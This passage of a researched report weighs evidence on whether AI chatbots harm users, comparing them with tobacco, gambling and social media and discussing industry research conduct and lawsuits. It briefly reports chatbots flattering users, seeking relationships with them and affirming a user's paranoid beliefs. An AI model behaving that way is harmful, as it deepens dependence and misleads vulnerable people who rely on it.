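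Workplace trials are even rarer. One is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, which Anthropic published in January 2026. In it, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who let it write the code. This fits the Stanford review, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the difference in scores may have other causes.

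Failing to learn something new is different from losing a skill one already has. The colonoscopy study in the previous section comes closer to measuring skill loss, but it compared doctors' results before and after their clinics introduced AI and did not assign the AI at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline. To test for skill loss properly, researchers could give AI to some experienced workers and not to others, then test both groups without it a year later.

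### What these studies would miss

Even the largest of these trials could easily miss a rare harm. If none of 2,000 participants suffers a psychotic episode, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670 (statisticians divide 3 by the number of participants). Among a billion users, that would be 1.5 million people. If a chatbot doubled the risk of a crisis that normally affects 1 person in 10,000 each month, a month-long trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the increase, and only the companies have access to so many users.

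Trials are also safer than ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants continuously and built in safeguards, which made severe outcomes less likely than they would be for someone using a chatbot alone. And people who agree to talk to an assigned chatbot for ten minutes a day may not be the people who would fall in love with one.

Most of the trials lasted six weeks or less, too short to detect slow harms, and the main ones recruited adults. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a survey in which 12 per cent of American teenagers said they turned to chatbots for personal support, but the trials provide no direct evidence of how this affects them. An ethics committee might hesitate to let researchers give companion apps to 13-year-olds, but would probably object less to paying teenagers who already use the apps to stop for a month.

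Many of the results describe older models. The studies led by Fang, Luettgau and Ibrahim all used GPT-4o, Kirk and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1, and some of De Freitas's results come from GPT-3. Newer chatbots could be better or worse for people. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found a steady increase in relationship-seeking behavior toward users. The results from Zhao and colleagues are the most current, because their participants gave up ChatGPT as it was in mid-2026.

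Trials of individuals can't measure effects on society as a whole either. Someone who gives up AI for two weeks can still ring a friend, but Tappin notes that if nearly everyone used chatbots for company, the friend might be busy talking to one.

The ratings below refer to how well the evidence supports each finding, not to how serious the harm would be.

| Outcome | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
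| Everyday ChatGPT use makes adults slightly lonelier | Zhao and colleagues: 0.10 standard deviations over two weeks | Low to moderate, from one trial with uneven dropout |
| A conversation with a chatbot eases loneliness briefly | De Freitas: better than YouTube, about equal to a stranger | Moderate |
| Chatbots have little effect on average well-being within a month | Zhao and colleagues; Kirk and colleagues | Moderate for adults |
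| Warm chatbots increase attachment | Kirk and colleagues: about 6 points out of 100 | High for attachment, low for addiction |
| Flattery makes people surer that they are right | Cheng and colleagues: about one point out of seven | High compared with a critical chatbot, low compared with a friend |
| Letting AI do the work reduces learning | The Stanford review; the trial with programmers | Moderate |
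| AI erodes skills that workers already have | The colonoscopy study, which was not randomised | Low |
| Rare crises, slow harms and effects on children | No trial large enough, long enough or with the right participants | Too little evidence to rate |

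## Which features AI products share with tobacco and drugs

Trials of chatbot users can't yet rule out rare crises, slow harms or harm to children, and people often fill that gap with comparisons to older products. A comparison can fill it only if the AI product shares the feature that causes the harm in the older one, and different harms can have different causes. Burning tobacco causes cancer but nicotine causes dependence, so even though AI products burn nothing, the comparison with tobacco may still be evidence that they cause dependence.

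| Feature | Cigarettes | AI products | Match? | Does the inferred harm depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route of injury | Smoke in the lungs, nicotine in the brain | Words, voices and images | Differs | Yes for cancer, no for dependence |
| Dose and response | Deaths rise with the number smoked | Heavy users are lonelier, for unclear reasons | Unknown | No, but a clear gradient would be good evidence |
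| Latency | Decades for cancer, less for dependence | Months for delusion, perhaps years for loss of skill | Varies with the harm | No, but it affects which studies can find the harm |
| Share of users harmed | Nearly two-thirds of long-term smokers die of it | No reliable estimate | Unknown, but surely far lower for deaths | Only if the claim is "as harmful as tobacco" |
| Benefit to users | Pleasure and relief | Large for many practical tasks | Differs | No, but the case for restriction does |
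| Safer substitutes | Nicotine patches and gum | Less flattering chatbots, search engines, other people | Partly matches | No |
| Harm to bystanders | Second-hand smoke | Fake sexual images, faulty software | Matches, by a different route | No, it is a separate harm |
| Maker can change it overnight | No, since all tobacco smoke is toxic | Yes | Differs | No, but studies go out of date |

Dose is harder to measure for chatbots than for cigarettes. Doll and Hill could measure dose by counting cigarettes because one cigarette is much like another. An hour with a chatbot might be spent practicing French or being encouraged to stop taking medication. Even if researchers find no link between hours of use and harm, the harm may still rise with something they didn't count, such as late-night conversations about suicide.

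In their chapter of *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch point out that people can't tell what caused a cancer that appears decades later, but have much better insight into which foods give them an allergic reaction. They think social media is more like the food, so they treat young people's own reports as evidence of causation. By the same reasoning, we should give some weight to a girl who says that a companion app keeps her awake, and less to a student's opinion of what ChatGPT has done to his writing, because he can't compare himself with the writer he would otherwise have become. Even reports of effects that appear quickly can be wrong, since doctors often find that people who believe they have a food allergy don't have one.

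Even a tiny share of a billion users is many people, so the share of users harmed matters less than it seems.

A product can harm bystanders even if its users aren't dependent on it. netwars' *In search of causality* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, generated 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks. When such images show real people, the victims may never have used Grok. This is a reason to regulate image generation, but it isn't evidence that Grok is bad for the people who chat with it.

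The largest practical difference is probably how much the maker can change the product. A cigarette company can't remove the danger from a product that has to be burned. Kirk and colleagues were able to make a language model warmer or colder, and a company could do the same for millions of users in a day. But a company that can remove a harmful feature may not have done so, and an update could introduce a new harm before anyone has finished studying the previous version.

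### The case against the comparison

The most detailed objections to the tobacco comparison come from people defending social media, so we need to check each one before applying it to chatbots. In *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits* (2026), Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that social media differs from tobacco in four ways: it carries speech, its users ingest nothing, it has important benefits, and psychiatrists don't recognise an addiction to it. The lawyer Preston Byrne makes many of the same points in *"Social Media Is as Dangerous as Smoking" Is a Lie*.

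The point about speech is a legal one. The US First Amendment protects speech but not cigarettes, so an American court might strike down a rule for chatbots that would be legal for tobacco. But a product that carries speech can still hurt people, just as a letter urging a depressed teenager to kill himself can. Byrne adds that social media lets people talk to other human beings, which counts in its favour. This doesn't apply to companion apps, because the companion is software.

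Users of AI products take nothing into the body. This difference is critical for cancer, emphysema and heart disease, so nobody can infer from cigarettes that a chatbot causes any of them. But people can become addicted without ingesting anything, so the difference isn't critical for dependence. Tews notes that American psychiatrists recognise one behavioural addiction, to gambling.

Stephen Balkam, the founder of the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), makes the strongest argument from benefits. In FOSI's *Social Media Does Not Cause Cancer*, he writes that cigarettes have no redeeming qualities, while social media can be good, bad or neutral for a given teenager at a given time. ChatGPT probably has a better claim to large benefits than Instagram does. But benefits don't prevent a harm, even when they outweigh it. Morphine is among the most useful drugs in medicine, and it is addictive.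 Benefits do change the remedy, however. The US Food and Drug Administration says that there is no safe tobacco product, so it makes sense for health authorities to aim for nobody to smoke. The same aim would make no sense for ChatGPT, which people also use for harmless tasks such as converting cups to grams.

The absence of chatbot addiction from the diagnostic manuals is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because psychiatrists and health officials can be slow to recognize addictions. The US Surgeon General's office didn't call cigarettes addicting until 1988, though smokers had been just as dependent in 1964. Still, critics can't cite an official diagnosis to support their view.

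Byrne has better evidence in a 2025 study by Anderson and Wood. They found that 18 per cent of Instagram users considered themselves addicted, but only 2 per cent scored as at risk of addiction on the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. They also found that describing ordinary use as an addiction made people feel less in control and blame themselves more, which is a good reason to be careful with the word "addiction". But Byrne calls the Bergen scale the standard instrument for diagnosing social media addiction, and Tews points out that this addiction has no official diagnosis. If there is no agreed definition of the disorder, the scale can't establish that only 2 per cent of users have it.

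### Prescription drugs, alcohol and gambling

Tobacco is famous, but other products match AI products better on the features that matter.

| Source | What it shares with AI products | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription opioids | Large benefits, with dependence in some users | A chemical acts on the brain, and doctors control the supply |
| Alcohol | Many users come to little harm and a minority to a great deal | A toxin, which also damages the liver |
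| Gambling | No substance, unpredictable rewards, software that the operator can adjust | Users lose money and try to win it back |
| Social media | The same phones and many of the same young users, with constant updates | Other people are on the platform |

Opioids are a better comparison than tobacco for a product that helps some people and harms others. Doctors ask who should take the drug, at what dose and for how long, and those questions also apply to a general chatbot. The comparison does not support the claim that chatbots cause dependence, because opioids do that by acting directly on receptors in the brain. The evidence also differs, since a company has to test a new painkiller in trials before selling it, while most AI products reach the public without any.

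A study of the average drinker's mood could easily miss the minority who become dependent. A chatbot trial that finds an average effect near zero could also miss harm to a minority of users, but that result is equally compatible with no harm to anyone.

Gambling is the best of these comparisons for dependence, because it shows that people can lose control of an activity that puts nothing into their bodies. A chatbot's varying answers also somewhat resemble a slot machine's irregular payouts. But gamblers often keep going to win back what they have lost, and a chatbot user usually has no losses to recover. The inference from gambling to chatbots is therefore weak if chasing losses causes much of the harm in gambling, and stronger if unpredictable rewards do. An experiment that varied how predictable a companion app's replies are would help to decide between these explanations.

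### The dispute over social media and adolescents

Social media is the closest comparison, and researchers have studied it for much longer than chatbots without agreeing on what it does to adolescents. Haidt and Rausch firmly conclude that the platforms are not reasonably safe for young people. On the separate question of whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s helped cause the rise in adolescent depression that followed in many Western countries, they think it probably did, but accept that this is harder to prove.

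Their case begins with testimony from young people, parents and company employees, then moves to the research. In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one. For girls the relative risk was 2.65, compared with 1.22 for poverty. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. By Cornfield's reasoning about smoking, a hidden cause could explain the girls' figure if it were somewhat more than 2.65 times as common among heavy users, and an unhappy home or trouble with friends might be that much more common among them.

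Experiments avoid that problem. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pools 32 randomised trials in which people cut down on social media or gave it up. Their well-being improved by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of a hundred people up about seven places. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, another meta-analysis, covers 35 studies and finds an improvement of 0.22 in depressive symptoms, with larger effects in longer trials. In an experiment Meta ran in 2020, users who left its platforms for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, an article by Haidt's group.

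Other studies of breaks from social media found less benefit. The psychologist Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an effect so small that it could have been zero. Haidt and Rausch object that he combined short breaks with long ones. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks of under a week made people feel worse (by 0.175 standard deviations), while longer ones made them feel better (by 0.156). Haidt and Rausch attribute the early dip to something like withdrawal. Yet the review described in PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* found no significant effect on pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings or life satisfaction. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) ran two large experiments before the 2020 US election and found only tiny benefits from leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks rather than one.

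There are also natural experiments, in which something other than a researcher determines who gets the product first. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* discusses a study of Facebook's gradual arrival at American colleges from 2004.

| Evidence | Change in mental health or well-being, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Ferguson: less social media | 0.09 better (plausible range −0.02 to 0.20) |
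| Burnell and colleagues: less social media | 0.17 better (0.08 to 0.27) |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*: depressive symptoms | 0.22 better (0.12 to 0.32) |
| Allcott and colleagues: six weeks without Facebook | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues: six weeks without Instagram | 0.04 better |
| Facebook arrives at a college | 0.09 worse |

The two sides disagree more about what these numbers mean than about the numbers themselves. Burnell and colleagues call their own result "only weak support" for restricting social media, while Haidt and Rausch count it among their best evidence. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale on which the average is about 51, the standard deviation is about 7, and a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7 per cent of people fall below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, or about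 1.5 points, only 5 per cent would, so a third fewer people would have scores that suggest depression.

Haidt and Rausch's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people on the edge of depression gain as much as everyone else, and that none of the gain comes from participants expecting to feel better, even though they always know they are taking a break. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* also starts from an effect of 0.22, but estimates that a worldwide reduction could relieve 17.5 per cent of cases, about half as many. If the true effect were 0.06, as in the Facebook experiment, Haidt and Rausch's calculation would give a fall of about a tenth.

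All of the trials in Burnell's meta-analysis recruited students or older adults, although the dispute is mainly about adolescents. The evidence on adolescents comes largely from cohort studies, and their results conflict. *How Do Social Media Use, Gaming Frequency, and Internalising Symptoms Influence Each Other?*, a study of 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, found no evidence that time on social media predicted later symptoms of anxiety or depression in girls or boys. De Bruyckere (2026), in *Social media and young people's mental health*, describes a Swedish study of more than 3,000 young people over five years with a similar result. But Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, followed 1,195 pupils in Melbourne and found a link. Pupils who used social media for over two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive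 symptoms a year later than those who used it for under an hour, by about 6 more cases per 100 pupils. Among girls aged 12 and 13 the difference was about 11 per 100, with a plausible range of 3 to 19.

The methods may explain some of the conflict. The Manchester researchers tested whether pupils felt worse than usual after using social media more than usual. This removes fixed differences between pupils, such as a difficult family, but it could also remove the effect of a habit that stayed equally heavy throughout. The Melbourne researchers compared heavy users with light users and adjusted for the differences they had measured. This method can detect the effect of a steady habit, but it can also make the effect of an unmeasured difference look like an effect of social media.

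The link between social media use and well-being also differs from the link between smoking and health. HealthDay's *Moderate Social Media Use Tied to the Best Well-Being Outcomes in Teens* (2026) reports a study of 100,991 pupils in which moderate users had the best well-being, whereas light smokers don't outlive non-smokers. This doesn't prove that moderate use is good for anyone, because the pupils who stayed off social media may have been unhappy for other reasons, such as having few friends to message.

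In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (2026), the psychologist Candice Odgers, probably Haidt's best-known critic, cites a National Academies of Sciences committee that found "small effects and weak associations". She argues that violence, stress at school and economic hardship predict young people's mental health problems more strongly than social media does, and that blaming social media distracts from those factors. International data partly support her view. Helliwell and colleagues report that Latin American countries combine heavy social media use with high youth well-being. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, a strong sense of belonging at school made about four times as much difference to life satisfaction as low social media use did.

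Social media can still be harmful even if something else is a larger cause, and whether a correlation is "small" depends on the comparison. In *Gaming and social media browsing*, browsing among girls correlated with symptoms such as anxiety and poor sleep 63 per cent as strongly as being bullied did. Few people would call bullying trivial. Odgers could fairly reply that neither correlation establishes a cause.

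### What trials of individuals can miss

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that social media may have large effects on society even when trials of individuals find small ones. In one American experiment, Facebook let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. This led to about 60,000 extra votes among the users themselves and another 280,000 through their friends. Similarly, a teenager who leaves Instagram by herself still has friends who spend their evenings on it, so we can't learn from her experience what would happen if they all left.

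Quitting a product may not undo its effects. Someone who gives up the language app Duolingo for a week will speak Spanish almost as well as before, so her week off wouldn't show whether the app had taught her anything. A trial of quitting can also be too short. Smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could make smoking look beneficial.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems to make effects look too small more often than too large. That makes a near-zero result less reassuring, but it isn't evidence of a large effect. We need studies of whole communities to find that evidence, and the existing ones are hard to interpret. The estimate for Facebook's arrival at colleges is no larger than those from most of the trials, although Facebook was a much simpler product in 2004. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and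 the United States in which mental health worsened as fast internet spread, but fast internet brought games, pornography and streaming as well as social media.

A trial in Bradford, England, should give better evidence on adolescents. According to its entry in the ISRCTN clinical trial register, *The In Real Life (IRL) Trial*, researchers will randomise groups of pupils aged 12 to 15 instead of individuals, so that friends can cut down on social media together. Lightfoot and Lewer expect results in spring or summer 2027 (*Adolescent perspectives on potential social media restrictions for under 16s*, 2026). Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s has been less informative so far, because three months after the ban began, account ownership had fallen only from 52 to 42 per cent (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Study*).

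The objections of Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't all apply equally to AI products. A chatbot doesn't connect its users to each other, so one person's results depend less on what her friends do. The Duolingo example applies fully to loss of skill, because a student who has never learned to plan an essay will still be unable to plan one after two weeks without ChatGPT.

AI products also share only some of the harms of social media. Both could make a teenager lose sleep, but bullying by classmates, sexual extortion by strangers and envy of influencers all require other people on the platform. Social media can also be hard to quit because other people use it. Haidt and Rausch describe college students who wanted to be paid to quit alone but would have paid to have everyone quit together. Someone who deletes a companion app doesn't lose touch with her classmates. But AI products might do harm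 that Instagram doesn't, because social media has no real equivalent of a simulated partner who is always available and never seems bored.

### A companion app, a general chatbot and a coding tool

The comparison with addictive products is most plausible for a companion app used by teenagers. The app offers affection at any hour, and Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots increased attachment in adults. People can become dependent without a drug, as some do on gambling. Vijayakumar and colleagues found the largest risks from social media at ages 12 and 13, which is some reason to worry more about younger users. But no trial has shown that these apps make teenagers dependent. The comparison makes dependence a serious possibility but can't replace a trial, and it gives no reason to expect physical disease.

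A general chatbot's effects vary from one use to the next. The same program helps one person write a cover letter and agrees with another that his neighbours are spying on him, so an average over both would describe neither. Prescription drugs are a better comparison than tobacco here, because with drugs we ask which people react badly and what warning signs they show. If we treated chatbots like tobacco, we would advise everyone to stop using them, and the first person would lose that help without any evidence that it was hurting him.

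A coding tool has hardly any of the features that make tobacco harmful. It offers no companionship, and a programmer who uses it ten hours a day may simply have a lot of work. The most likely harm to her is that she never learns to do what the tool does for her, as in the trial where programmers with an assistant did worse on a quiz. Satellite navigation and pocket calculators also do people's thinking for them, so they would be much better guides to that harm than cigarettes. Bystanders, in this case the people who rely on her software, could suffer from a bug that she no longer knows how to find.

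## What tobacco companies' conduct tells us about AI companies

AI companies hold most of the data about their products, such as who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning and what about. If they hide evidence of harm in that data, as tobacco companies did with theirs, published research will make the products look safer than they are. Comparing the companies' conduct therefore affects how far we can trust the evidence on harm, but it isn't direct evidence that a chatbot hurts anyone.

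### What the tobacco companies did

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ten years later Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. That was 25 years before the US Surgeon General's office publicly called nicotine addictive.

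The companies told the public something else. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that the companies ran in more than 400 newspapers in 1954, reaching an estimated 43 million readers. The company presidents who signed it said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to work closely with the people who protect public health. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton ran the campaign, which aimed to make the companies look responsible and to create doubt about the research.

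The companies also paid for research. Their Council for Tobacco Research boasted in 1986 that it had spent more than $130 million on independent work, which had led to nearly 2,600 papers. The figures were true, and a good deal of the science was sound. But most of the money went to research that had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred studies that linked lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, the industry's side showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

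In 2006, after a nine-month trial, federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the main American cigarette companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. She found that they had lied about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and their marketing to young people, and had suppressed research. An appeals court upheld her main findings in 2009.

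Kessler could compare the companies' private documents with their public statements, and she knew which were true because doctors had long since established what smoking does. Neither is possible yet for chatbots. Expressing doubt is deceptive only when the speaker has good reason to know better. A tobacco executive who called the evidence inconclusive in 1965 had such reason and was misleading people, but an AI executive who says today that nobody has shown chatbots to be addictive is describing the research correctly.

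### Who pays for the research

Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to know whether technology companies' money could influence universities the way tobacco money had. They looked up the computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and checked whether each person had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

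| Faculty | Funded by a technology company | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Those who work on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Those who have published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

If we also count support during graduate study and past jobs, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers whose history is known had some financial tie to these companies. The funding of 16 others is unknown, so the share with direct funding could be from 39 to 71 per cent.

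AI ethics researchers were no more likely to have company funding than AI researchers in general. This is consistent with technology companies funding AI research of every kind because they use it, rather than picking out scientists whose views would help them, as the tobacco industry's lawyers did. Such funding can still affect what people study, because a professor who needs a grant has some incentive to choose a question the funder likes, even if nobody asks her to.

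Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge limits to their comparison. They don't claim that the companies intend to distort research, since no lawsuit has forced the release of internal documents that would prove it. They accept that four elite universities aren't typical, that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that deaths from smoking are easier to identify than damage from an algorithm. They also say they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because early readers had refused to believe that funding could sway anyone. Provoking that reaction may be a good way to make academics think about conflicts of interest, but readers don't learn anything about Google from it. The survey also ended in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't show who funds research on chatbot users.

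Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, concentrate on how a company can mislead people without faking results, for example by publishing selectively. If each study of a harmful product has a 20 per cent chance of missing the harm, a company that runs ten studies has an 89 per cent chance that at least one will miss it. The company can then publish that study and withhold the rest.

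Another way is to apply different standards to good and bad news. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers used a limit of 10 per cent. Their collaboration with outside academics on the 2020 US election found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 per cent less. The figure for chance was 1.5 per cent before the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested and 7.6 per cent afterwards, so they didn't count the result as significant. It would have counted under the 10 per cent limit that Meta used for well-being. Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the fault lies in the looser standard for benefits.

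A company can also avoid finding out whether its product causes harm. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children who used its virtual reality headsets. They reported that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about those children. Meta replied that if anyone had deleted data, it was to protect minors' privacy.

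Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect "much the same" from AI companies as from the tobacco, asbestos and oil industries, but nearly all their examples of buried research come from Meta's social platforms and headsets. Their main example involving language models is Timnit Gebru, who they say lost her job at Google for refusing to retract a paper on the models' problems. Google said she had resigned. Their list of earlier industries also includes only those caught burying research, so it leaves out companies that had nothing to hide.

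The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts at the request of the state's governor, uses the tobacco comparison more cautiously. It cites the industry's history as a reason for transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, and states that the comparison is not meant to attribute the same motives to AI companies. That argument doesn't depend on chatbots being harmful, since open records would also help show that they are safe, if they are.

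### How much reassurance to take from silence

People often point out that no one has published proof that a product does harm. This is reassuring only if someone would probably have published such proof had it existed. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

Imagine 1,000 new products, 500 harmful and 500 harmless. If companies report openly, 20 per cent of the harmful products have no published finding of harm, because researchers sometimes miss things. The figure for harmless products is 95 per cent rather than 100, because a few studies raise false alarms. Now suppose companies instead hide what they find, so that 90 per cent of the harmful products have no published finding of harm.

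| | Harmful products with no finding | Harmless products with no finding | Share of these that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report openly | 100 | 475 | 17% |
| Companies bury findings | 450 | 475 | 49% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence, here silence, is if the product is harmful than if it is harmless. Under open reporting it is 20 divided by 95, or 0.21, so silence is good evidence of safety and the chance that a silent product is harmful falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If companies bury their findings, the ratio is 90 divided by 95, or 0.95, and silence is almost no evidence either way.

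Concealment weakens the reassurance, but it does not show harm. Even in the second row, the share of harmful products is slightly below the 50 per cent we started with. A critic who argues that a company must be hiding something terrible because it has published nothing is treating a lack of reassuring evidence as evidence of harm. Her argument would be stronger if she knew that the company had hidden a particular study.

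Usually we don't know whether a company buries its findings. If we think there is an even chance that it does, a harmful product would go without a finding 55 per cent of the time, halfway between the 20 per cent for an honest company and the 90 per cent for one that buries its findings. The ratio is then 0.58, and the chance of harm falls from 50 to 37 per cent. This is some reassurance, but much less than we would get from a company we knew to be honest.

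Outside researchers can restore most of the information lost when companies hide harms. Suppose they get full access to the data and detect three-quarters of the harms that would otherwise have stayed hidden, without raising extra false alarms. Only about 23 per cent of harmful products would then have no finding against them, and the ratio would drop to 0.24, nearly as low as if the companies had been honest. Giving researchers access may therefore be easier than finding out whether executives are trustworthy.

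An honest company that never looks for a harm publishes no evidence of it, and neither does a dishonest company that finds the harm and hides it. This matters most for rare crises, which only the companies have enough users to detect. It matters much less for average loneliness over a few weeks, since Zhao and colleagues could pay people to stop using ChatGPT without OpenAI's help.

### How open AI companies have been

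In 1954 tobacco companies reassured the public about their products, whereas leaders of AI companies warn the public about theirs, as Dario Amodei did on *60 Minutes*. But he wasn't talking about dependence, and a company can be open about other dangers while keeping quiet about that one.

AI companies have also published findings that don't flatter them. OpenAI worked with MIT on the trial in which heavier users of ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, and Anthropic published the experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant learned less. OpenAI also released estimates of how many users discuss suicide or show signs of psychosis. It is hard to imagine a cigarette company doing the same in 1955. These publications are evidence that the companies don't hide every unfavorable finding, but we can't learn from them what else the companies have found.

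Some of the published figures are less informative than they look. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's claims that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. If 99 teenagers in 100 spent 12 minutes a day on it and the other spent five hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night. OpenAI could address both points by publishing how many teenagers use it for more than, say, two hours a day, and what those teenagers use it for.

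Outside evaluators now work inside some AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Tobacco companies never gave their critics comparable access. But METR specialises in what models can do by themselves and whether people can control them, so its staff may learn little about lonely users of a companion app.

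The month before, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. But the three said they feared that what the company told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If so, employees will report fewer problems whatever the reason for the firings, and we should be slightly less reassured when none come to light.

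### What the verdict against Meta and Google decided

Social media companies have had to hand over internal documents and defend themselves before juries, which AI companies have barely begun to do. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jurors awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. The jurors found that the companies knew or should have known of the danger to minors and failed to warn of it adequately, so the verdict concerned their conduct as well as the harm.

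To prove causation, K.G.M.'s lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that it was the only or main cause. Meta blamed her turbulent home life, but a juror could have agreed that it mattered a great deal and still voted against Meta. Civil juries also need only find a claim more likely true than not. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently dissented.

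The verdict also concerns one person. If Instagram seriously harmed one girl in 10,000, a jury could rightly decide in her favour even if a good study of average users found no effect. A jury could also be wrong about K.G.M. even if social media harms many teenagers. Lawyers had selected her case from thousands as a test, and nobody can estimate from one case how many of the others would succeed.

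The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to set the verdict aside. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that Meta had caused the plaintiff's harms. A judge making such a ruling decides whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict and doesn't have to agree with it. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026).

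No second Los Angeles jury has ruled on the claim. The next two teenagers due for trial settled or dropped their claims (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). Meta then settled with both plaintiffs in the following trial, and Snap, the last defendant, settled during jury selection (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

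### What Meta's settlement with the states shows

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) calls it the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, but that ranking is by amount of money and doesn't compare the harms.

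A company may settle a lawsuit because it expects to lose or because it can't afford even a small chance of losing. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the four states whose case was already on trial wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties. If Meta's lawyers thought there was a 10 per cent chance of having to pay it all, the expected loss was $20 billion, and settling for $17 billion made sense even if they believed the company had done nothing wrong. It made even more sense because Meta will pay less than $13 billion if Google and TikTok don't adopt some of the same changes. A company that knew it was guilty would also have wanted to settle, so the settlement is weak evidence either way.

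The states accused Meta of making deceptive statements about risk, using features that induced compulsive use, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The accusation about data could be true even if Instagram had never made a child unhappy. The size of a payment isn't a reliable measure of harm either. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, more than the whole settlement with the states, after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta says it will appeal.

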